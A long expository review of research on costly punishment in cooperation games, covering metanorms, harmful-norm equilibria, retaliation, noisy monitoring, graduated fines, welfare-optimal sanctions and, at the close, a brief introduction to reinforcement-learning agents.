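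Much less is needed to sustain punishment, because punishers rarely have to act when nearly everyone obeys. Someone must first break the rule by mistake. For punishment to be due at the second stage, someone else must also fail, by mistake, to punish that violation. If agents make mistakes with probability e and each act of punishment costs γ, the conformity needed at stage i is approximately

α = (eγ/β)(Ne)^(i−1).

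The table gives the values for groups of 20 with e = 0.01, γ = 0.5 and β = 1.

| Last stage of the chain | Average loss from punishing | Conformity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing rule-breakers | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Punishing those who let rule-breakers off | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Punishing those who let non-punishers off | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

Each added stage makes both figures five times smaller. Any conformity, however weak, will therefore sustain punishment at some stage. Punishers at that stage make people worse off if they don't punish at the stage below, and so on down to the rule itself, provided the fines for breaking it are large enough. This works only in groups with fewer than 1/e members, which is 100 here. In larger groups somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so adding stages no longer reduces what punishers lose by punishing.

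Conformity favours whatever is already common, and a population in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable. To explain cooperation, Henrich and Boyd therefore need something else that favours good rules, and they turn to competition between groups. If people sometimes imitate members of a neighbouring group who are better off, rules that raise payoffs can spread from group to group. This makes b matter again, because the group in the example that earned −14 under a bad rule would look poor beside neighbours with no rule, who earn 0. Harmful rules should last longest where groups are isolated or where people can't tell that their neighbours are richer because of the rule they follow.

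Natural selection might not weaken a harmful rule. Henrich and Boyd calculate that once punishment is established, genes that make people less prone to break the rule by mistake will usually spread, because people who make mistakes get punished. Their formula doesn't include b, the benefit of cooperation to the group, so the same argument would apply to genes for obeying a harmful rule.

### An equilibrium at 99 degrees

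Game theory has a more general version of this result, and a thought experiment about thermostats shows how extreme it can be. A hundred prisoners share a hot room, and each sets a dial anywhere from 30 to 100. The temperature in Celsius is the average of the dials, and every prisoner wants it as low as possible. They choose again every ten seconds, indefinitely.

All 100 prisoners set their dials to 99. They follow the rule that if anyone goes below the agreed setting, everyone must choose 100 in the next round, after which the setting returns to 99. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees, to (30 + 99 × 99)/100 = 98.31. The next round is then 1 degree hotter, at 100 instead of 99, so the prisoner ends up 0.31 degrees worse off overall than by obeying.

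Refusing to join in the punishment doesn't benefit a prisoner either. A prisoner who chooses 30 in a round when everyone should choose 100 lowers the temperature to 99.3, but this violation triggers another round at 100. The rule therefore includes its own metanorm. The rule holds as long as the prisoners give the next round at least 70 per cent of the weight they give the present one.

Everyone choosing 99 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Folk theorems describe which outcomes can be equilibria when players meet repeatedly. In the version that applies here, players are infinitely patient, and almost any average payoff the game can produce can be sustained in equilibrium if each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did. A prisoner who always chooses 30 can keep the temperature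 to at most 99.3, whatever the other 99 do. Any constant temperature from 30 up to just below 99.3 can therefore be an equilibrium.

That range includes a comfortable 30 degrees, and the theorem gives no reason to expect 99 instead. It shows that a terrible outcome could sustain itself, but it does not show how likely a population is to reach it. Centola and colleagues make the same point about harmful norms. In a summary of his research for the Dutch institute NIAS, Macy adds that game theory cannot explain how a population falls into the trap.

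The thermostat equilibrium is also fragile. The threat of punishment deters one prisoner from deviating, but not two together. If two keep their dials at 30 whatever happens, punishment raises the temperature only to 98.6, so everyone is still better off than at 99. The prisoners would not stay at 99 under the imitation dynamics used in most of the simulations above, either. They all feel the same heat, so nobody does better than anyone else or has a reason to copy one setting over another. If the prisoners could leave for somewhere cooler, punishment could no longer keep them following the rule, which is the limit Fowler found for punishment when people can opt out.

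Costly punishment can make such traps more common by lowering the payoff that players can guarantee themselves. In a repeated two-person dilemma, patient players can already sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating, so they do not need the power to harm each other, and giving it to them adds worse equilibria. The case for punishment is stronger in a large group, where a player who stops contributing hurts everyone, not just the defector.

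### Enforcing a rule one privately rejects

Centola and colleagues used a simulation to study how a population might arrive at a harmful rule. They start from cases where most people dislike a norm but believe that others support it. In one study they cite, college students were less comfortable with drinking than they thought their peers were. Fear of disapproval can explain why such people comply, but why they would press others to comply is less clear. Centola and colleagues suggest that people who merely go along worry about looking insincere, and that enforcing the norm is an easy way for them to look like true believers.

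Centola and colleagues model a population with a few true believers, who always comply with the norm, and a large majority of disbelievers, who privately oppose it but hold their views less strongly. True believers who are dissatisfied with the behaviour around them may press others to comply. Disbelievers may press others to deviate, but under enough pressure they comply and may even enforce the norm themselves. Enforcement by disbelievers is called false enforcement.

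A disbeliever with conviction S, a number between 0 and 1, complies if

(neighbours enforcing the norm − neighbours enforcing deviance) / all neighbours > S.

A disbeliever with eight neighbours and a conviction of 0.3, for example, gives in when three neighbours enforce the norm and none oppose it, because 3/8 (0.375) is greater than 0.3. If that disbeliever also starts enforcing the norm, the pressure on neighbouring disbelievers rises.

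Highly unpopular norms never took over when every agent was connected to every other, probably because the few believers put too little pressure on the rest. By the formula, ten believers among a thousand agents exert a pressure of only about 0.01 on each disbeliever. When agents respond only to their immediate neighbours, a few believers can make up a large share of an agent's neighbours, and the norm can take hold locally and then spread.

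Centola and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that the norm was less likely to spread when there were more true believers or more ties between distant parts of the network. A distant tie may bring in one enforcer, but one enforcer among eight neighbours exerts a pressure of only 0.125, too weak to move the disbeliever in the example. The tie also exposes local enforcers to people who still deviate. More believers might reduce enforcement because those surrounded by compliant neighbours have less reason to press anyone. To spread in this model, a harmful norm therefore needs a cluster of supporters who still have someone to convert.

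The norm needs neither a ruler to impose it nor disbelievers who are mistaken about its merits. But the agents respond to pressure by a fixed rule instead of copying whoever earns more, so the model assumes a willingness to enforce, which Boyd and Richerson tried to explain with payoffs. That willingness is hard to check in a real community because an observer can't easily tell a false enforcer from a true believer. Whether people are willing to enforce the norm also affects how long it will last. If they comply only because they wrongly expect others to punish them, a single open dissenter may be enough to end the norm, whereas false enforcers will punish the dissenter.

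### When contributing makes everyone poorer

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Klaus Abbink and three colleagues report an experiment in which contributing to a shared pot reduced both the contributor's payoff and the group's. With a multiplier of 0.8, for instance, the group would get back 0.8 units for every unit paid in. Paying in nothing therefore makes sense whether participants care about their own payoff or the others'.

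Players nevertheless contributed more when they could punish one another, and the group earned less as a result. In a second experiment, a majority of participants judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not the game included punishment.

Most of these players apparently thought that people ought to contribute, so they did not need to hide their opinions as the disbelievers in the simulation did. They may have carried over a norm from ordinary life, where paying into a common pot usually does some good. Punishment then made people follow the norm more closely in a game where contributing did harm. The experiment is good evidence that people will enforce a harmful rule that resembles a useful one. It is weaker evidence for Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can stabilise anything, because the norm already existed and could have survived without anyone punishing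 those who failed to punish.

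## Retaliation, mistakes and severity

In most of the models so far, a fined agent either puts up with the fine or changes its behaviour. People often retaliate instead. Blood feuds are the extreme case, but a colleague who is told off for arriving late may also find a way to get even. Retaliation is a response to a particular fine, unlike the unprovoked punishment of cooperators in the previous models, but it also harms people who contribute.

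### One fine and its answers

In this example, one punisher and one defector from the group of five take turns fining each other, starting with the punisher, with γ = 0.3 and β = 1 as before. The table shows their running losses.

| Fines so far | Punisher's loss | Defector's loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (by the punisher) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 (by the defector) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
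| 3 (by the punisher) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 4 (by the defector) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

Each time the defector fines the punisher back, their losses become equal again, and the defector still has the 1 unit it did not contribute. If the defector contributes from then on, the group gains 2 a round, of which the punisher gets 0.6. The punisher therefore recovers the 0.3 it spent in one round if the defector does not retaliate, but needs three rounds to recover its losses after a single counter-fine. If the two never meet again, the punisher recovers nothing.

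Retaliation also raises the share of punishers that a population needs. Suppose defectors answer a share q of the fines they receive, once each, and the punishers leave it at that. On average, each defector then costs a punisher γ + qβ, and each punisher costs a defector β + qγ. In a large population of only punishers and defectors, the two types earn the same when the share of punishers is

w = (γ + qβ + 0.1) / ((1 + q)(β + γ)).

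The 0.1 is the 0.4 that a defector gains by not contributing, divided among its four co-players. Without retaliation, w is 31 per cent, as before. It rises to 40 per cent if defectors retaliate after one fine in four, and to 54 per cent if they retaliate after every fine.

Larger fines do little to offset retaliation, because the retaliation grows with the fine. Tripling the fine β to 3 lowers the threshold from 31 to 12 per cent when nobody retaliates, but only from 54 to 52 per cent when every defector retaliates. With full retaliation, no fine can bring the threshold below half. Tripling the fine also raises the total payoff lost in each exchange of punishment and retaliation from 2.6 to 6.6.

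### When people can answer back

*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) found that people retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a game without punishment.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, an earlier working paper (Nikiforakis, 2004), gives detailed figures for 84 students. They played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with 20 units each per round. In a second stage they could assign punishment points, each of which took a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. In a third stage they learned who had punished them and could punish those people in return. Nobody else could act in this stage, so nobody could respond to the retaliation within the round. Some students met new partners every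 round, while others stayed in the same group. The table shows average contributions, including those from two small control sessions without the third stage.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New partners, no retaliation possible | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| New partners, retaliation possible | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Same partners, no retaliation possible | 6.4 | 14.8 |
| Same partners, retaliation possible | 3.5 | 8.4 |

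(The 5.0 is the average of the three sessions. The paper gives 3.8, which does not match its own session figures.)

Punishment still raised average contributions, but the increase did not last when retaliation was possible. By the final round, contributions had fallen to about 3 units with either kind of matching, compared with 9 and 12.5 in the controls. Students punished less often than in a similar experiment by Fehr and Gächter, although they had more free riding to punish. Only about 30 per cent of those punished contributed more afterwards, compared with 78 to 89 per cent in Fehr and Gächter's. One student assigned 77 points over the ten rounds and still failed to get the group to cooperate.

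Students retaliated against 25 per cent of punishments from new partners and 30 per cent of those from permanent ones. Most retaliators gave back at least as many points as they had received. Students earned less with punishment than without it in nine of the ten rounds with new partners and six of the ten with permanent ones. The difference shrank towards the end, mainly because students had largely stopped contributing and punishing.

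These results depend partly on who can punish whom. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, also let players punish others for how they had punished. Wolff (2009) reports in *Counterpunishment revisited* that cooperation fell less when everyone could act in the second punishment stage than when only retaliators could. Wolff also reports that, with several more stages, cooperation stayed low in an experiment in Rennes but was as high as with ordinary punishment in one in London. Long feuds were rare in a third experiment, in Bonn, where the players' choices determined the number of stages. The longest exchange lasted eight stages and the next longest six.

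Communication may matter more than the rules of punishment. Andrighetto and colleagues found that players contributed and earned more when they could communicate and had fixed identifiers, whether or not they could retaliate.

### Retaliation in evolving populations

Marco Janssen and C. Bushman simulated the problem in 2008 by adding retaliation to earlier models of how altruistic punishment evolves. Janssen reports in the program's description, *Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation* (2013), that neither cooperation nor altruistic punishment evolves in larger populations once retaliation is possible. This fits the calculation above, in which retaliation makes it harder for punishers to get started.

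Retaliation costs defectors 0.3 each time and gains them nothing in a single encounter. In *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, Wolff (2012) objects that Janssen and Bushman assume retaliation, even though it could not evolve in the situations they study. In his model, agents play repeatedly in groups of three. Punishers stop punishing as soon as someone retaliates, but keep cooperating as long as at least one other member does.

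A defector who retaliates against two such punishers loses 2 × (1 + 0.3) = 2.6 in the first round. After that, nobody punishes it, and it saves the cost of contributing every round. If it saves 0.4 a round, retaliating yields more than cooperating in groups that stay together for more than 6.5 rounds on average. Repeated meetings therefore help defectors who can outlast the punishers, whereas they helped punishers in the simulations of Krasnow and colleagues, where agents always obeyed those who had punished them.

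In Wolff's model, punishment cannot maintain full cooperation if there is any mutation, because second-order free riders spread. Punishment can still break up a population of defectors. The result is a stable mixture of conditional cooperators and defectors, from which punishers may have disappeared.

Small differences in how readily people retaliate may also decide the outcome. In an example from Wolff's 2009 model, which combines payoffs with some conformity, 67.5 per cent of the population start as punishers. With one stage of retaliation, the population ends in defection if 37 per cent of agents are retaliators but in cooperation if 36 per cent are. Wolff suggests that such differences between groups of students could explain the conflicting experimental results.

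With four stages of retaliation, however, even the population with 37 per cent retaliators ends in cooperation. The model measures differences in payoff relative to the largest difference possible in the game. Longer feuds increase that maximum, so the punishers' ordinary losses have less influence and conformity has more. This reason for cooperation is less convincing, because people probably would not worry less about a loss just because a worse one was possible.

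### Order through fear

The threat of violence can also keep the peace. In the first model in *Cooperation Via Intimidation* (Patrzyk and Takáč, 2017), agents of different strengths meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cooperates if it thinks the other is stronger and defects if it thinks the other is weaker. Afterwards they may fight. Pacifists never attack, avengers attack defectors, bullies attack cooperators, and harassers attack everyone. The loser and eight onlookers remember the winner and then overestimate its strength in later encounters.

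The population started with only pacifists, but harassers took over because they built a reputation fastest, by beating weaker agents who had cooperated. In a population of 50 with strong deterrence, both agents cooperated in 75 per cent of encounters, compared with about 20 per cent without these reputations. Fights remained rare because most agents feared each other.

This order breaks down in larger populations. An agent can remember at most 50 others, which is enough in a population of 50 but only a tenth of a population of 500. Strangers judge each other's strength fairly accurately, so the stronger agent defects and the weaker one cooperates. This happened in 59 per cent of encounters in a run with 500 agents.

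Patrzyk and Takáč then let onlookers join the fights, either as "rangers", who attack defectors, or as "thugs", who attack cooperators. If rangers always cooperate, thugs take over and nearly everyone defects. Rangers who defect against known defectors can prevail in small populations, but they succeeded in only 65 per cent of runs even under favourable conditions, and thugs always won when there were 500 agents.

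Fear leads to cooperation in the first model because Patrzyk and Takáč assume that frightened agents cooperate. The harassers punish cooperators as readily as defectors, so they are not enforcing a rule about contributing. If agents responded to fear by avoiding one another or arming themselves, the population might be just as peaceful without being cooperative.

### Fining the wrong person

In the group-competition models, agents sometimes defected by accident and were fined for it. When observation is unreliable, punishers also fine agents that did contribute.

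Suppose all five members of a group are punishers and all contribute, but each has a 10 per cent chance of looking like a defector. With the usual values, an agent mistaken for a defector loses 4 in fines, so each agent loses 0.4 on average. Each also pays an average of 0.12 to fine others by mistake, and therefore earns 1.48 instead of 2, even though nobody has defected. Contributing is still the better choice, because a real defector loses the full 4 every time. But because the mistaken fines never stop, a plain cooperator in this group would always earn 0.12 more on average than the punishers, just as it would keep an advantage if they paid a fixed cost of monitoring.

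Ambrus and Greiner (2012) tested the effect of such errors in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*. Students played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three and contributed either all or none of their 20 units. In half the versions, the public record showed a contributor as a non-contributor 10 per cent of the time, and players knew this. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the target in the regular version and 6 in the strong version. The 2011 version of the paper gives these averages per round, with earnings after all punishment.

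| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, 10% errors | Earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, stronger punishment meant higher earnings. With errors, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but produced the lowest earnings in the experiment. Players spent more than twice as much on it as they did with accurate records, and earnings did not recover in the second half of the game. Average earnings were lower than with no punishment, but the evidence for this loss is weaker than the averages alone would imply, since a simple comparison of groups found no significant difference (p = 0.32). Earnings did differ significantly between regular and strong punishment.

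Contributors who were fined were less likely to contribute in the next round, which helps explain the loss. Fines also had less effect on actual defectors, perhaps because they expected to be fined now and then even if they contributed. Strong punishment partly overcame both problems, but contributors wrongly recorded as defectors lost heavily. A single co-player could take 30 units from such a contributor, as much as the contributor would earn in a round when everyone contributed.

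*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) varied how unreliable players' information was and also found that punishment can lower welfare when that information is noisy. Its games were shorter, so players had less time to recover the early costs of punishing.

One remedy is to make punishment a joint decision. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that cooperation and earnings were higher when groups voted on whom to punish, whether or not the records contained errors. Voting seems to have helped mainly by preventing antisocial punishment, which made punishment depend more on how much a member had contributed.

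### Strict or graduated fines

Many legal systems match the penalty to the offence, and the political economist Elinor Ostrom found graduated penalties in long-lasting communities that manage a shared resource. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, compared graduated and strict penalties in a simulation of 2,500 agents. Agents can contribute any amount from 0 to 1, and each has its own threshold for an acceptable contribution. A strict punisher imposes the full fine on anyone below its threshold and no fine on anyone above it. A graduated punisher reduces the fine smoothly as the contribution rises.

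Strict punishment produced more cooperation on a lattice, while graduated punishment produced more when agents met at random. Cooperation did not evolve in either setting if the fine was the same regardless of how much the target contributed.

The difference depends on whether a small improvement reduces an agent's fine. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an agent contributes 0.2. Under a strict rule, raising its contribution to 0.3 lowers its payoff because the fine stays the same, while under a graduated rule the fine falls. Mutations in this model change contributions by only about 0.01, so agents can rarely reach a distant threshold in one step. On the lattice, neighbours' contributions and thresholds rise together, so a small step is often enough to avoid the fine. Among random partners, thresholds vary, and a strict punisher may give up some of its own payoff to impose the maximum fine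 on an agent it never meets again.

Both results rely on an unusual rule for how strategies spread. Agents with low payoffs are more likely to die and be replaced, so an agent can benefit just by harming its rivals. Contributing helps rivals survive, which is why a larger multiplier r led to less cooperation. Fines also took 10 units from the target for each unit the punisher spent. In the random-matching case, Shimao and Nakamaru's analysis guarantees that punishment will grow more severe only if this ratio exceeds the number of opponents, which was eight. The three-to-one ratio common in experiments would not meet that condition.

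Shimao and Nakamaru expect strict punishment in small, stable societies and graduated punishment where people move around. Ostrom's communities don't fit this well, because they are long-lasting but use graduated penalties. Mistakes and retaliation, which the model leaves out, might explain why. If someone contributes 0.52 but appears to contribute 0.48, a strict punisher with a threshold of 0.5 imposes the full fine, while a graduated punisher takes only slightly more than it would have for 0.52. The strict fine gives a person who did nothing wrong a much stronger reason to stop contributing or to retaliate.

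## When cooperation rises but everyone is worse off

In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment with unreliable records, groups that could use ordinary punishment contributed more but earned less on average. The same can happen without errors or retaliation, because every fine destroys some payoff that extra cooperation has to replace.

### The break-even condition

Each act of punishment costs the population β + γ, because nobody receives the fine or the fee. If the defector then starts to contribute, its contribution c grows to rc, a net gain of (r − 1)c per round. Suppose the fine leads to T extra rounds of contributing. The population comes out ahead if

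T > (β + γ) / ((r − 1)c).

With the usual values (β = 1, γ = 0.3, r = 3, c = 1), this is 1.3/2 = 0.65. A fine that produces one extra round of contributing therefore adds more to the total payoff than it removes.

In practice the requirement is usually higher. With two punishers, as in the group of five above, the defector must contribute for 1.3 extra rounds, and with four for 2.6. If only 30 per cent of fines work, as in Nikiforakis's 2004 sessions, the requirement for a single punisher rises from 0.65 rounds to about 2.2. A multiplier (r) of 1.6, which is common in experiments, raises it by the same amount even if every fine works. If r is below 1, as in Abbink's experiment on harmful norms, no number of extra rounds is enough.

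Punishment reduces payoffs least when the threat alone is enough to deter defectors. A pool with a standing fee loses this advantage because punishers pay even when there is nobody to punish. Ohdaira (2022), in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, tried to reduce the fee in a simulation where agents paid into the pool only if they earned less than their neighbours, and were more likely to pay when the gap was larger. More punishers survived than under ordinary peer or pool punishment, but the average payoff was about the same as under peer punishment.

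Jaffe (2004), in *Altruism, altruistic punishment and social investment*, also compares losses and gains for the individual and for society. In his simulations, altruistic punishment could not maintain altruistic behaviour by itself. The behaviour lasted only if it eventually benefited most individuals. Jaffe therefore describes punishment as a social investment. He finds it very efficient at enforcing norms, though how efficient depends on how the simulated society divides its labour.

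### Short games and long games

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, had 104 students play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a player could cooperate (pay 1 to give the other 2, or 3 in a second version), defect (take 1 from the other) or punish (pay 1 to take 4 from the other). Control groups could only cooperate or defect. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, and students changed partners after each game.

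The payoffs in the table follow from how often students chose each move. Cooperating adds 1 unit to the pair's total, or 2 in the second version. Defecting only moves a unit from one player to the other, and punishing lowers the total by 5.

| | Cooperation | Punishment | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 2, no punishment | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| Benefit of 2, with punishment | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
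| Benefit of 3, no punishment | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| Benefit of 3, with punishment | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

In the first version, cooperation more than doubled, which raised the average payoff per player by 0.31 per round, but punishment lowered it by 0.38. In the second version, the gain was slightly larger than the loss. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average payoff in either version.

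The games were so short that even punishment that always worked would not easily have made up for the units it destroyed. After any given round, a pair could expect to play three more. Turning a persistent defector into a cooperator would therefore add an average of 3 units in the first version and 6 in the second, while the punishment destroyed 5. The gain doubles if the punisher would otherwise have defected too.

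The students who earned most punished least. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished anyone, and in both versions the lowest earners tended to punish most. Dreber and colleagues checked whether the high earners had simply met nicer partners by looking at what students did right after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish. This is still a correlation, and some students may have punished because they were already losing.

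Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) tested whether punishment leaves people better off if they play for longer. According to *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008), 207 people played in fixed groups of three and knew in advance whether the game would last 10 rounds or 50. Each player received 20 tokens per round. Each token put into the pot returned half a token to each of the three members, and a player could give up one token to make another player lose three.

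In the 10-round games, players who could punish contributed 3.6 more tokens per round than those who could not, but earned 4.7 less. In the 50-round games, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more. Each contributed token adds half a token to the group's total, so punishment must have destroyed about 6.5 tokens per player per round in the short games and about 1.8 in the long ones.

The extra rounds gave players more time to recover early losses and also changed behaviour from the start. Yong reports that in the first ten rounds, players in the long games contributed more and punished less than players in the short games. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a statement from the University of Nottingham, explains that when people expected to stay together, the mere possibility of punishment was enough to sustain cooperation. Some players still punished free riders in the last round,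 when punishment could no longer influence anyone, and average earnings dropped sharply.

Length of play therefore explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Dreber and colleagues had acknowledged that punishment might raise average payoffs in longer experiments. Their finding about individuals could also hold in long games, because second-order free riders can earn the most even when punishment benefits the group.

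Another advantage of the long games was that punishers were anonymous and their targets could not retaliate. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports a 30-round experiment with 120 students in fixed groups of four, one version of which removed this protection. The table shows averages per player for the second half of the game. The last column is how much less students earned than they would have from their contributions alone.

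| | Contribution | Earnings | Destroyed by punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 | – |
| One anonymous punishment stage | 14.8 | 27.7 | 1.2 |
| Repeated punishment, known identities | 12.5 | 24.3 | 3.2 |

With anonymous punishment, earnings in the first 15 rounds were almost exactly the same as without punishment, and in the next 15 they were significantly higher. When students could retaliate, some groups fell into feuds, and earnings in the second half were not significantly higher than without punishment (p = 0.88). Contributions did not differ significantly between the two versions with punishment, so a comparison of cooperation alone would have missed the problem. (The paper's overall average for the version with retaliation, 23.0, is lower than its averages for both halves, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

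### When reputation is cheaper

People can also discourage defection by refusing to help anyone with a bad reputation, and they lose nothing by refusing. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, compared this with punishment. In their model, a donor meets a recipient and can help (lose c so that the recipient gains b), do nothing, or punish (lose γ so that the recipient loses β). Everyone then gives the donor a good or bad reputation according to a shared norm, but with probability μ they assign the wrong one. The accuracy of reputations is q = 1 − 2μ, which is 1 without errors and 0 if reputations are random.

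Across all 576 combinations of 64 norms and nine rules of behaviour, only two of the rules can sustain cooperation. Both help recipients with a good reputation, but one refuses to help those with a bad reputation, while the other punishes them. Refusal works if qb exceeds c, where q is the accuracy of reputations, b the benefit of receiving help and c the cost of giving it. Punishment works if q(b + β) exceeds both c and γ, where β is the fine and γ the cost of imposing it. Punishment can therefore sustain cooperation at lower accuracy, because a bad reputation brings a fine as well as a loss of help. Donors who don't fine a recipient with a bad reputation get a bad reputation too, so the norm includes a metanorm.

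Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, gives the average payoffs, counted over one turn as donor and one as recipient:

- with refusal, (1 − μ)(b − c)
- with punishment, (1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(β + γ)
- with universal defection, 0

Even when everyone follows the rule, a share μ of the population has a bad reputation by mistake, and other agents keep fining them. So where punishing them and refusing to cooperate with them would both sustain cooperation, punishment always produces a lower payoff.

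Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example with b = 2, c = 1, γ = 0.5 and a fine of β = 2. Refusal is best if q is above 1/2, punishment is best between 3/7 and 1/2, and universal defection is best below 3/7. If the fine rises to 2.5, punishment is not best at any value of q.

In this example, punishment can sustain cooperation down to q = 1/4, well below the point where it stops being worthwhile. At q = 0.3, agents help in 65 per cent of encounters but get an average payoff of −0.225. They would be better off if nobody helped or punished anyone, but a single agent that stopped following the rule would do worse than the rest. Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated two groups with different norms, whose members could move to the group with higher payoffs, and the more efficient norm quickly won.

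The narrow range depends on the kind of error. Murase also lets defectors disguise their actions, so that observers recognise only a share ξ of defections. Refusal then works only if qξb > c, and punishment only if qξ(b + β) > c. If observers recognise 40 per cent of defections but otherwise assign reputations fairly accurately (q = 0.95), then with the payoffs of the example above, refusal fails (0.76 < 1) but punishment works (1.52 > 1). The average payoff is 0.91, close to the maximum of 1, because few agents have a bad reputation by mistake. Fines are therefore most useful when defectors are hard to catch but innocent people are rarely blamed.

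An experiment by Rockenbach and Milinski (2006) combined punishment with reputation. Participants played a public goods game, then could punish one another, and then chose whether to help one another. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a review, reports that participants punished much less often when they could build a reputation. They mainly punished free riders, and fined them more heavily than they did without reputation. The combination made cooperation more efficient, and participants preferred it when they had a choice. Words alone may be a weaker substitute for punishment, judging by the title of *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*.

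According to a 2015 simulation study, punishment can also help agents that already rely on reputation. The 50 agents collect energy and can give some to poorer neighbours, more readily to those with a good reputation. An agent's consumption rises with the square of its energy, so inequality wastes energy. Agents can also give up 1 unit to take 5 from a much richer neighbour. The table shows the average energy per agent over the last 10,000 of 30,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs.

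| | Scarce resources | Medium | Plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 138 | 204 | 270 |
| Anyone can punish anyone | 131 | 166 | 216 |
| Only agents with a better reputation can punish | 149 | 193 | 258 |
| Everyone shares the costs and the fines | 154 | 199 | 263 |
| Outside guards punish the worst reputations | 149 | 199 | 266 |

Unrestricted punishment was the worst option at every resource level, and more than half of it was antisocial. The restricted forms helped only when resources were scarce. In that setting, agents did not share significantly more often with punishment than without it, so the differences in welfare must have come from how well they shared and how much they spent on punishing.

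These agents punish neighbours for being rich, whether or not they share. Rich agents also burn energy fastest, so part of the benefit may come from reducing inequality, especially where the fines go back to everyone. Reducing inequality cannot be the whole explanation, because the guards choose their targets by reputation and do nearly as well.

### Choosing the fine that maximises welfare

Researchers have generally judged rewards and punishments by how much cooperation they produce, as *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out. They often look for the cheapest incentive that raises cooperation to a target level.

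*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead maximises the total payoff of all agents minus what the institution spends. The agents play either a public goods game or a game in which one agent can give up c to give another b. Each unit the institution spends on punishing a defector reduces the defector's payoff by a fixed amount, and both the spending and the loss count against welfare.

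They prove that the best fine is either zero or close to the amount that exactly cancels the defector's advantage. Cooperation alone would favour a larger fine, since in this model it keeps rising with the fine. How far the two goals diverge depends on the payoffs, as two examples with 100 agents show:

| | b = 5, c = 0.2 | b = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector's advantage | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| Defector's loss per unit spent | 0.6 | 1 |
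| Spending needed to cancel the advantage | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| Total payoff destroyed per fine | 0.67 | 2.04 |
| Gain per round from one more cooperator | 4.8 | 1 |
| Rounds needed to break even | 0.14 | 2.04 |

In the first case, which Nguyen and colleagues use, a positive fine maximises welfare when agents respond strongly to differences in payoff (strong selection). The best fine for welfare can then be almost identical to the fine needed for 99 per cent cooperation. In the second case, their formula gives a best fine of zero under strong selection, although the institution would have to spend more than 1.02 per defector to get most of the population to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues chose a benefit 25 times the cost because the best fine was often zero under less extreme conditions.

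*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) also finds, in agent-based simulations with and without fixed neighbours, that the spending per individual that maximises welfare differs significantly from the spending that minimises cost or maximises cooperation.

Rewards usually do better than fines by this standard, because they pass money on instead of destroying it. If both have the same effect per unit spent, Nguyen and colleagues' condition implies that rewards yield higher welfare than fines in a population of 100 as long as at least 9 per cent of the spending reaches the cooperators.

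The welfare measure favours this result, however, because it adds up payoffs only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. Once everyone cooperates, there is nobody left to fine, while the institution may have to keep rewarding everyone. The measure therefore leaves out the period when punishment reduces payoffs least, which is the same period that made it worthwhile in the 50-round games. It also adds up payoffs over time, and populations stay mixed for longer when cooperators and defectors earn the same. This is partly why the best positive fine is close to the one that makes their payoffs equal. If mutation is rare, a population spends nearly all its time in uniform states, so a measure of long-run average payoff could justify fines that this one rules out.

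## Agents that learn to punish by reinforcement

In most of the simulations so far, agents copy or inherit strategies that have done well for others. A reinforcement-learning agent instead adjusts its behaviour by trial and error, using only the rewards it receives. This changes both how fines affect defectors and how punishers come to stop punishing.

### The learning loop

The agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a reward and revises its estimate of how good that action is in that situation. In Q-learning, a common method, the revision is:

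new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + d × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, much as mutation introduces new strategies in the earlier models. When there are too many situations to list, a neural network computes the estimates.

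Fines affect these agents more directly than they affect agents that learn by imitation, because a defector that is fined lowers its own estimate of the value of defecting without needing another agent to copy.

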